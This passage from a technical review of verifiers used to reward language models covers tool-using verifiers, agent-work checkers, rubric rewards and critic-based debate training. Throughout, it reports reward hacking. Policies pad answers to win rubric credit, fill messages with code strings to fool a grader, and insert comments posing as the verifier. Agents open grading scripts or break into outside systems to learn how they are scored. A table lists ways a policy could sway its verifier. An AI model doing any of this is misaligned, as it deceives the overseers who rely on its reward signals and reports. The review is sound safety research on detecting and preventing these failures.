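In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead gave a seven-billion-parameter verifier tools to search Wikipedia, research papers and medical literature. They trained it on 27,000 pairs of long answers. In each pair, a model had written the better answer with access to a source document and the worse one without it. On new pairs of the same kind, the verifier picked the better answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a text-only verifier trained on the same pairs.

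That test favours a verifier that can find the source document, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary responses. On RewardBench, OpenReward scored 77.7%, and the best text-only verifier of its size in the comparison scored 78.5%.

### Verifiers take shortcuts too

A verifier trained with reinforcement learning can exploit its own reward. When Hu and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, their verifier tended to skip the search and guess. When they also rewarded it for choosing the right tool, even if its verdict was wrong, it searched far too much. They finally rewarded tool choice only when the verdict was correct.

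*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case from the training of Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter verifier for programming contests. Arbiter reads a problem and a program, runs tests of its own choosing, and decides whether the program is correct. In a trial run, the reward depended only on that decision. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one.

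This probably happened because 85% of the training programs were wrong. A verifier that rejected everything would have earned an average of 0.85 per program without running any tests. Deng and colleagues therefore made most of the reward for a rejection depend on providing a *counterexample*, a legal input on which the program fails.

| What the verifier does with a wrong program | Reward |
|---|---|
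| Rejects it | 0.05 |
| Supplies working code that generates a test input | 0.05 |
| Generates an input that the problem allows | 0.10 |
| Generates an input that makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

A verifier that rejected every program without evidence would now earn about 0.04 per program. Correctly accepting a program still earns the full reward without evidence, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The verifier can still guess that a program is correct, but with this training set it would be right only 15% of the time.

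Without tools, the starting model found a counterexample for 16% of wrong programs. This rose to 41% with tools and to 63% after training with the new reward. On a benchmark of 900 contest programs, the accuracy of its accept-or-reject decisions rose from 71% with tools alone to 87% after training.

GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, did better still without any tools, finding counterexamples for 82% of the wrong programs. Its output cost about $0.29 per program, compared with less than half a cent for Arbiter. Tools made a small verifier much better value but did not make up for all of the difference in ability.

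Deng and colleagues also tested how well Arbiter could select from many programs, which is more demanding for a verifier than grading one. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote a pool of programs for each problem, and the researchers picked at random from those that Arbiter accepted.

| How they chose the program | Correct, pool of 8 | Correct, pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 66.2% | 66.2% |
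| Accepted by Arbiter | 76.8% | 82.6% |
| Perfect verifier | 81.1% | 86.3% |

A larger pool gives a verifier more chances to accept a wrong program, but here it led to better choices. In Zhou's coding experiment, choosing by a small model's own verdicts barely helped, though the models and problems differ too much for a direct comparison. Arbiter's result suggests that a verifier that runs programs can still choose well from a large pool. Selection is a milder test than training, however, because it doesn't change which programs the model writes.

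Arbiter's training also depended on things that unverifiable domains lack. To decide whether a counterexample worked, Deng and colleagues needed a reference solution and a program that checked whether the input was legal. A short story can't be checked this way because it can't be run on a test input.

### Checking an agent's work

Work done by agents falls between these cases, because some of what a user wants is a matter of judgement, but a verifier can check many requirements against the agent's files and actions. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sauron, a verifier for such work. It inspects the final state (the files and data the agent leaves behind) and a log of everything the agent did.

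In one of their examples, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replied only that it had updated the report. The log contained 51 events, and the rubric had 30 criteria. One criterion was that the Amazon total in the report matched the account data. Sauron handled it in four steps:

1. A small model grouped the criteria that would probably need the same evidence. The Amazon criterion went with one about whether the agent had consulted a particular bank account.
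2. An investigating model searched the files and the log through queries that return only short extracts. It found a total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
3. The investigator submitted each finding as a claim with the location of its source, and Sauron went back to that source to check it. A program compares exact values. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model sees only the claim and the passage it cites.
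4. The investigator proposed a verdict, which Sauron accepts only if the checked claims support it. Because the totals differed, the criterion was unmet.

If a claim's source can't be retrieved, Sauron rejects the claim. If the investigator runs out of budget before settling a criterion, the criterion counts as unmet, so an agent gains nothing by making its work hard to check.

The researchers tested Sauron on 100 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out in a simulated environment, with 2,586 human-labelled criteria. They also inserted 13 kinds of failure into other runs, including made-up claims and shortcuts that resemble reward hacking, and paired each of the 637 faulty runs with a clean one. The table compares Sauron with Gandalf, a verifier that explores the agent's files, and Autorubric, which normally reads only the response. All three use GPT-5.6 Sol. F1 here accounts for both the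 unmet criteria a verifier misses and its false alarms.

| Verifier | What it could inspect | F1 on labelled criteria | Inserted failures caught | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and log | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, given the log | Final state and log | – | 74% | 7% |
| Autorubric | Response | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |
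| Autorubric, given the log | Response and log | – | 84% | 13% |

Access to the log alone turned Autorubric from a grader that flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones into a fairly good detector. But when an agent tried to save something and the attempt had no effect, the log recorded the attempt, and only the final state showed that nothing had changed. Even with the log, Gandalf and Autorubric did worse than chance on these cases, while Sauron distinguished every faulty run from its clean partner.

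Checking claims against their sources mattered less. Without this step, F1 fell by 0.03 and cost by 40%. When Sauron could inspect only the final state, F1 fell by 0.15.

Sauron disagreed with the human labels on 65 criteria, and all but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion. In 34 cases, for example, Sauron rejected work for failing the literal wording or one part of a criterion that people judged it had met overall. Better tools would not resolve such disagreements. The disagreements would probably be more common on tasks like medical advice, where much of the grading is interpretation.

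None of this work had been optimised against Sauron, because the agent received no reward from the verifier and the researchers designed the inserted failures themselves. Sanayei and colleagues say that their results do not establish robustness to a policy trained to exploit Sauron. A miss rate of 3% means that about 19 of the 637 failures went undetected, and training could reinforce anything those failures have in common.

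### An exploit during training

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training an agent against a verifier that checks its actions. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference list of actions that solve each task. A program compares exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model compares free text, such as the content of a message.

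In search tasks, the verifier graded only the agent's final message to the user. During reinforcement learning, the agent began to fill this message with increasingly complex strings of code. This complexity led the language model grading the message to accept it, even though it contained no meaningful answer. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit in later runs by adding a general check on message style.

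This verifier made no tool calls of its own, so the case doesn't show how a tool-using verifier would fail. But it had a reference answer and a program for the exact comparisons, which should have made it harder to exploit than most verifiers in unverifiable domains. The agent exploited the one part of the grading that relied on a language model to interpret free text. Sauron also relies on a language model for this, both when it investigates and when it checks claims that need interpretation.

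The verifier in Gaia2 also does very well on fixed work, agreeing with human labels on 98% of 450 runs. A language model that received all the actions and criteria at once agreed on only 72% and accepted many failed runs.

### More for a policy to influence

A verifier that reads only the response can be misled only by what the response contains. Each tool gives the verifier more evidence, but the policy can influence much of it.

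| What the verifier uses | How a policy could influence it |
|---|---|
| Files | Write misleading content, or text meant to sway the verifier |
| Action log | Take actions that look like careful work |
| Web pages | Cite pages that support it, or publish one |
| Results of running the policy's code | Write code that behaves differently under test |
| Tests and grading scripts | Read or change them, if it has access |

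The agent can't edit the log that the environment records, but it still affects what the log contains by choosing which actions to take. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train software agents partly on a language model's verdict about whether each stage of the work met its goal, which might be to keep fixing and retesting a program until it works. They point out that an agent could run the same test several times without fixing anything, and the verifier might count this as persistence. They therefore use simple programs to detect and penalise repeated or empty commands. These programs can only take reward away, so the agent can't earn any by satisfying them.

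Evidence is more useful if the policy can't control its content. In the house-fund example, the agent wrote the report, but the account data came from the simulated bank. Sauron compared the two and caught an error that it could not have found in the report alone. If the agent had also been able to edit the account data, the two totals could have matched and still been wrong.

The grading process also needs protection. Sauron can read the agent's files but not change them, and it runs its own code on a separate copy. Deng and colleagues ran each contest program in an isolated environment and kept the official tests hidden from the verifier. Such barriers matter more as agents become more capable. The o3 snapshots that Højmark and colleagues studied sometimes opened grading scripts. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's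 systems during a test, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Tools could therefore change the kind of exploitation as well as its amount. Almost any policy could falsely claim that a report exists, but a verifier that opens files will no longer accept the claim alone. The remaining exploits may require the policy to arrange files and actions so that they look right. Exploitation should then start later, as with verifiers that reason for longer, but it would be harder for people to notice.

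### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the same policy twice against the same verifier, giving the verifier tools in only one of the runs and keeping everything else the same. That would be the obvious way to measure the effect of tools.

Some studies come close to isolating how a verifier's tools affect the policy it trains. Xu and colleagues compared verifiers trained with and without Python, but they tested them on fixed responses and left their use in training policies to future work. Hu and colleagues trained policies on their verifier's choices. A seven-billion-parameter policy averaged 45.9% on three question-answering tests before training, 47.1% after learning from a text-only verifier and 48.0% after learning from the tool-using OpenReward. However, the two verifiers had also learned from different data. The experiments with retrieval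 have a similar problem, because the rewards that used searches also measured something different from the general quality score. Hu and colleagues also trained the policy with DPO on existing responses, so it had no chance to adapt to either verifier's mistakes.

Contest programming would be a good stand-in task for comparing verifiers with and without code execution, because hidden tests can show whether the policy is really improving. Both versions of the verifier could learn from the same data, as in the study by Xu and colleagues, with code execution switched off for one. A third run should give the text-only verifier enough extra reasoning to match the compute the tools use. Otherwise, any benefit might come from the additional computation.

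The policy would have to train long enough for its reward to diverge from its results on the hidden tests. If this happened later with the tool-using verifier, the tools would have extended the useful part of training. The researchers would also need to check what the policy had learned to exploit in each run, since a later failure could be subtler.

A similar experiment with agents would be closer to the work developers care about, but it would cost far more. Sauron's grading cost about $3 per task, so grading one pass through 20,000 prompts with 16 attempts at each would cost about $950,000. With Arbiter, the verifier's output for the same number of contest programs would cost about $1,400.

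## Grading against written criteria

Sauron graded each agent's work against a rubric. Teachers have long marked essays this way, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers adopted rubrics first to evaluate language models and then to train them. A rubric replaces the question of how good a response is with many narrower ones, such as whether it names the danger signs of a fever. Narrow questions are easier for a verifier to answer correctly, but the policy can still exploit the verifier's mistakes and whatever the rubric leaves out.

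### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The verifier sets $g_k$ to 1 if the response does that thing and to 0 if not. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A rubric for the parent with the feverish baby might have four criteria. The weights below are the ones Gunjal and colleagues use for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls.

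| Criterion | Weight | Brief response | Thorough response | Blank page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C needs to see a doctor | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Names three danger signs | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Explains how to keep the baby hydrated | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Recommends aspirin | −0.9 | No | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 | 0.9 / 2.9 = 0.31 |

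The blank response earns 0.31 just for not recommending aspirin. HealthBench instead subtracts penalties from the positive points, which gives the brief response 0.50, the thorough one 0.55 and the blank one 0. The choice of formula doesn't affect GRPO, because the responses keep the same order and relative distances. But the weights do affect it, and here the thorough response outscores the brief one despite recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for babies.

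One way to use a rubric is to judge each criterion separately and add up the verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by instead showing the verifier all the criteria together and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10.

### The case for rubrics

Training with rubrics improved the policy's score on HealthBench by up to 31% relative to training on plain marks, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by 7%. The smaller gain is in some ways more convincing, because the GPQA-Diamond questions are multiple-choice and a policy can't raise its score much by impressing a grader.

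Criteria suited to the prompt worked better than a generic list applied to every prompt. A model could write them. Training with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers gave a HealthBench score of 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics. Rubrics helped verifiers of every size pick the better of two answers, and helped small verifiers most.

Later projects used rubrics for longer work. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter agent to search for sources and write research reports. The agent averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9, and cost roughly a thousandth as much per question. Goel and colleagues also used rubric rewards to train the model whose research plans human experts preferred in their study.

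Apart from GPQA-Diamond and the human preferences, most of this evidence is scores from language models grading with rubrics. These scores can't show how much of the improvement came from exploiting the grader.

### Credit for criteria that responses do not meet

To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The verifier was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as a reference verifier. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

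Every 25 steps, the training verifier and the panel graded the policy's responses to 300 held-out prompts in each domain. The researchers then looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training verifier accepted at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject:

$$E = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

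$N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If a policy gains credit for three criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the whole panel rejects only the second, the exploitation rate is 0.7 / 2.0, or 35%.

| Domain | Verifier | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
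| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The graders in two runs differed by 9 percentage points in agreement on medical responses. Most new credit was undeserved by the end of one run, while most of it was deserved throughout the other.

The exploitation rate is a share, so it also rises when real improvement dwindles, even if the policy gains undeserved credit no faster than before. This probably explains part of the rise in medicine. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, which a different model graded against physicians' rubrics.

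| Step | Panel's score, GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench, gpt-oss-120b run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 33.2% | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 36.5% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 36.9% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 400 | 36.5% | 28.0% | 31.3% |
| 450 | 36.0% | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The GPT-4o-mini run peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of what it had gained. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising and gave no reason to stop. (A signal in the policy's own word probabilities, the self-internalization gap, did turn at about the right time.)

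When GPT-4o-mini graded responses to medical prompts, the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points for each of the policy sizes, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, although the panel gave the larger policies higher scores.

When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts, gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the 15–28% of new credit that the panel rejected in the gpt-oss-120b runs may have been deserved. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts somewhat less well, so panel error less easily explains the rise in its runs, though each setting had only one training run.

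A second group found the same pattern with newer policies. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on GPT-4o-mini's rubric scores and also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade their outputs. On the hard part of HealthBench, Claude's score for the 8B policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On research questions, Claude's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

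### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training verifier had been wrong in 53,447 cases and had a smaller model sort the descriptions. The errors fell into three types that were about equally common. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Response that the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names three danger signs and says when to seek help | Names the signs but not when to seek help |
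| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that aspirin is unsafe for babies | Recommends paracetamol and never mentions aspirin |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Says that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C needs to see a doctor | Says that fever in young babies can be serious |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. The policy wrote more and more text that nearly met the criteria, and the verifier accepted it as meeting them. The policy apparently did not need to find a more unusual way to raise its score.

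All three errors can recur on almost any prompt, and Li and colleagues found this kind of shared error the most harmful in their multiplication experiment. Rubric writers can make the first type rarer by splitting compound criteria. Reducing the other two requires a verifier that credits only what the response contains.

Verifiers can also be biased toward features unrelated to the criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for self-praise to a rubric reward. The policy scored 36.1% on HealthBench after training with the bonus, 47.4% after training without it, and 42.8% before training.

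### When the rubric omits what matters

Even if a verifier applied every criterion correctly, the policy could raise its reward by getting worse in ways that no criterion covers. A stronger verifier would not detect this because it would grade against the same criteria.

To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final responses of the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b with those of the starting model. When the panel of three models graded with the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged the responses without the rubrics, they preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts. The models also rated both sets of responses on a scale from 1 to 7.

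| Quality | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that rubrics mostly list things to include. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or other unwanted content. The imbalance is understandable, because an expert can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer might mislead.

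A response can meet a "mentions X" criterion by adding a sentence, and it loses no points if the sentence is unnecessary. Suppose a rubric has 18 such criteria worth 0.05 each and one criterion worth 0.10 for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer that mentions five of the 18 things scores 0.25 + 0.10, or 0.35. A long answer that mentions eight of them scores 0.40 even if it makes several false statements, because it loses only 0.10 no matter how many it makes.

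The trained policy behaved much like the long answer. Its responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, while the share it met of the criteria for avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to append, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. As responses to a prompt met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

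These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with a better-balanced rubric to test the explanation. The graders without rubrics also had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favoured the starting model's style. That instruction seems right for medical advice, but other instructions might have produced a smaller gap.

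On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41 during training, while its HealthBench score rose by about ten points. HealthBench is itself a rubric, with 76.1% of its weight on things to include, so a higher score does not establish that the answers improved. A stronger verifier still reduced the decline in overall rating. In science, the rating fell by 0.31 with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier and by 1.65 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

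### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every step. The simplest way to vary the target is to ignore some of the criteria at random. Yang, Guo and colleagues dropped 30% or 50% of them at each step, and dropped the same ones for every response in a group to keep the scores comparable. A template that makes any answer look well organised then earns credit only on the steps when organisation is graded.

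Claude's score for the 8B policy on research questions fell 21.5 points from its peak under the full rubric, 18.0 points with 30% criterion dropout, and 16.4 points with 50%. The peaks were about the same height, so dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Dropping similar criteria together worked better because no near-duplicate remained to reward the same habit.

DR Tulu writes new criteria instead. Before training, GPT-4.1 searches the web for each question and writes a starting rubric from what it finds. At each training step, it reads the policy's responses and adds two kinds of criteria. Positive ones reward useful content that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative ones penalise bad behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise. To limit the list, the system keeps only the new criteria on which the responses' scores vary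 most.

The model scored 54.7 before training. After 500 steps, it averaged 56.7 with starting rubrics based on searches, 55.6 with rubrics written from memory, and 54.8 with one general rubric. In longer runs, the evolving criteria raised scores by as much as two points, and their advantage grew over time.

A growing advantage could mean that the new criteria were blocking exploits, or just that they were teaching the policy more. Shao and colleagues did not measure how much credit was undeserved, but they observed that runs with higher training reward did not always do better on the benchmarks. The benchmarks also use rubrics, though people wrote or checked them.

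The rule for retaining criteria also has a weakness. The system discards a negative criterion once every response in a group has the fault it penalizes, such as copying sources, because the criterion then gives them all the same score. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a related method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most. On medical prompts, the method's average score late in training, as graded by Claude, was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for an ordinary fixed rubric. The method never adds criteria, so it is only loosely comparable to DR Tulu.

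In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) train the policy together with the model that writes the rubrics. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and DeepSeek-V3.2 grades every answer with every rubric. The policy's reward is its average score. The rubric writer's reward is higher when its rubric spreads the answers' scores widely, contains varied criteria and resembles HealthBench's own rubric for the prompt. Its reward also increases if the policy can use the rubric to revise its answers to score higher on HealthBench's rubric.

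The results below are for Qwen3-4B. RaR-Medicine is another set of medical questions with rubrics, and MT-Bench scores general conversation from 1 to 10.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.8 |
| HealthBench's own, fixed | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.0 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.7 |
| EvoRubrics without HealthBench's rubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.6 |

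With fixed rubrics, the policy improved on the benchmark it was trained for and got worse on the other two. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but so would narrow training, and much of the drop on RaR-Medicine came from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning began. EvoRubrics largely avoided these losses as long as HealthBench's rubrics anchored the rubric writer. Without those rubrics, the policy did nearly as well on HealthBench but worse on the other benchmarks. An unanchored rubric writer can earn reward for criteria that separate answers by trivial differences.

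DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the policy in both training and testing, so these experiments can't show whether the policy was exploiting its verifier. Ding and colleagues warn that the policy may learn to exploit quirks of the learned reward. They also ran each experiment only once.

The method by Motwani and colleagues has better evidence behind it, since human annotators preferred its stories. It starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always has half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. The policy kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, but the method also compares responses in pairs, so the schedule may not explain all of the improvement. Annotators can easily see padding in a story, but they may not notice a false medical claim as easily.

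### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers could also look for gaps in a rubric before a policy has the chance to exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this with a group of language models that attack and repair each rubric for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. The verifier grades the response. If it earns full marks, a separate model checks that the defect is real and serious.
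3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the response no longer earns full marks.
4. A reviewer confirms that the new criteria catch the defect and preserve the valid old ones.

In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia earns full marks. A repaired version of the rubric catches the mistake.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which the better one was known. Repaired rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out flawed responses. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

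Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies with rubrics for 2,000 everyday requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On AlpacaEval, the 7B policy trained with the repaired rubrics won slightly fewer comparisons than the one trained with the best rival's rubrics (39.6% against 40.0%), but it was ahead after a correction for length (33.6% against 31.9%). This suggests that the repairs reduced the incentive to pad responses, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues call the result indirect evidence about reward hacking. An outside panel like the one in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues would give more direct evidence, by checking newly credited criteria during training and judging the responses without a rubric.

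Attacking a rubric before training can expose omissions that a stronger verifier would never report. But the attack makes at most seven attempts per prompt, while a policy may generate hundreds of responses to the same prompt, and training reinforces whichever ones score well. The attacker and the model that confirms the defects must also be able to recognize what a good answer contains. If neither can identify a particular rash as a sign that a baby's fever is an emergency, the repaired rubric will still give full marks to an answer that leaves out the rash.

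## Trained critics and verifiers that keep learning

Even a repaired rubric stays fixed during training, and so do most of the verifiers in the experiments so far. Once a policy finds an error in a fixed verifier, it can exploit that error until training ends. In response, developers can train a critic to find flaws in the policy's answers, or update the verifier as the policy changes.

### A critic that earns reward by objecting

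Researchers proposed training models through debate in 2018. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early test on reading comprehension, in which a verifier was 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained against each other. Those debaters had to defend whichever answer they were given. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the policy write its own answer and asked whether a critic would stop it from exploiting the verifier.

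They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The verifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. It solved 67% of held-out problems, slightly more than the policy did at the start, but the policy soon overtook it.

The policy played two roles. As the solver, it reasoned privately and wrote a solution. As the critic, it read the problem and the solution, reasoned privately again, and wrote a short critique. The verifier read everything except the private reasoning and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times for each solution. If $r$ is the share of the eight verdicts that accept the solution, then

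$$R_{\text{solver}} = r \qquad\qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r$$

If six verdicts accept the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1 (a *constant-sum* game), so the critic can gain only what the solver loses. The same model was trained in both roles, but after training the developers would use only the solver's first answer.

If the solver learns a style that makes the verifier accept wrong answers, training without a critic reinforces that style. When a critic is trained alongside them, it is rewarded for any critique that exposes a wrong answer, and it gets more training against the style as the style becomes more common.

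But the critic gets just as much reward when the verifier rejects a correct solution. What the solver learns depends on the gap between the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions, as it did with random errors. These invented figures show how a critic could widen or narrow that gap.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
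| Critic that mostly finds real errors | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Critic that talks the verifier into rejecting almost everything | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

### What the critic changed

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures.

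After accuracy peaked, training with a critic kept it near that level for the rest of the run, whereas without a critic it fell while the reward kept rising. With the critic, the verifier's verdicts also stayed about as closely correlated with the truth for much longer. In an unverifiable domain, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so keeping the gains matters more than two extra points.

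Without a critic, the solver also learned to insert comments that posed as the verifier or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The verifier's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the solver did not learn to insert such comments, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

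Part of the benefit may come from slower training, since a policy that changes more slowly should take longer to find exploits. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would show how much this matters. The comparison pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and there was only one run with true answers.

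Another experiment suggests why exploits spread so easily. Kenton and colleagues found that training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on new ones. The gap grew a lot when the reward came from the true answers, but only a little when it came from the verifier. They attribute this to a verifier making similar errors on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

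### Keeping the critic from exploiting the verifier

In early runs by Kenton and colleagues with no length limit, the critiques kept getting longer. The verifier was biased towards long arguments, so the critic won on almost every problem and the solver's accuracy collapsed. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits worked about equally well.

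A 150-word limit can leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. The critic has an advantage over the solver because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the verifier unless something restrains it.

One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to real errors. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved the same way as a critic told to attack. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The reward also taught a solver to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

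Kenton and colleagues also weakened the verifier by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic still helped, and letting the solver write a rebuttal helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal verifier with a critic alone. A rebuttal did not help the normal verifier.

The arguments were poor. Against the weakened verifier, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. Yet the verifier focused more on the mathematics when it was given both sides.

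Other ways of changing the game failed:

- When the verifier compared two solutions and chose the better one, the policy exploited it faster than when it judged them singly.
- Solutions in short numbered steps, meant to make checking easier, peaked at a lower accuracy and then got worse faster.
- Allowing draws, or using a critic that did not learn, worked no better than having no critic.

The verifier also limits how much a critic can achieve. In one test, a critic trained with the true answers learned to judge solutions fairly well, but it improved only slowly when it was instead rewarded for convincing the frozen verifier of the truth.

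### Why critics mislead some verifiers

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with a concurrent project in which debate training raised the solver's accuracy but worsened exploitation of the verifier. The critic learned to condemn almost any solution in harsh, emotional terms, and the verifier rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver could still improve because correct solutions remained somewhat more likely to win than wrong ones.

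The critic had much the same incentive in both projects, since it gained from any rejection and lost nothing by making a false accusation. But the concurrent project used a smaller policy (a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters), limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, and gave it easier problems, most of which it could already solve. Kenton and colleagues allowed long private reasoning but kept the critiques short. It isn't clear which of these differences protected the verifier.

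It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did not help. They also cite a study that imitated training by selecting the best of many attempts. In that study, a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured, without any training, whether a critic makes a weaker verifier's verdicts more accurate. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree with the solution or object to it. For comparison, they had the solver argue for its own answer without a critic.

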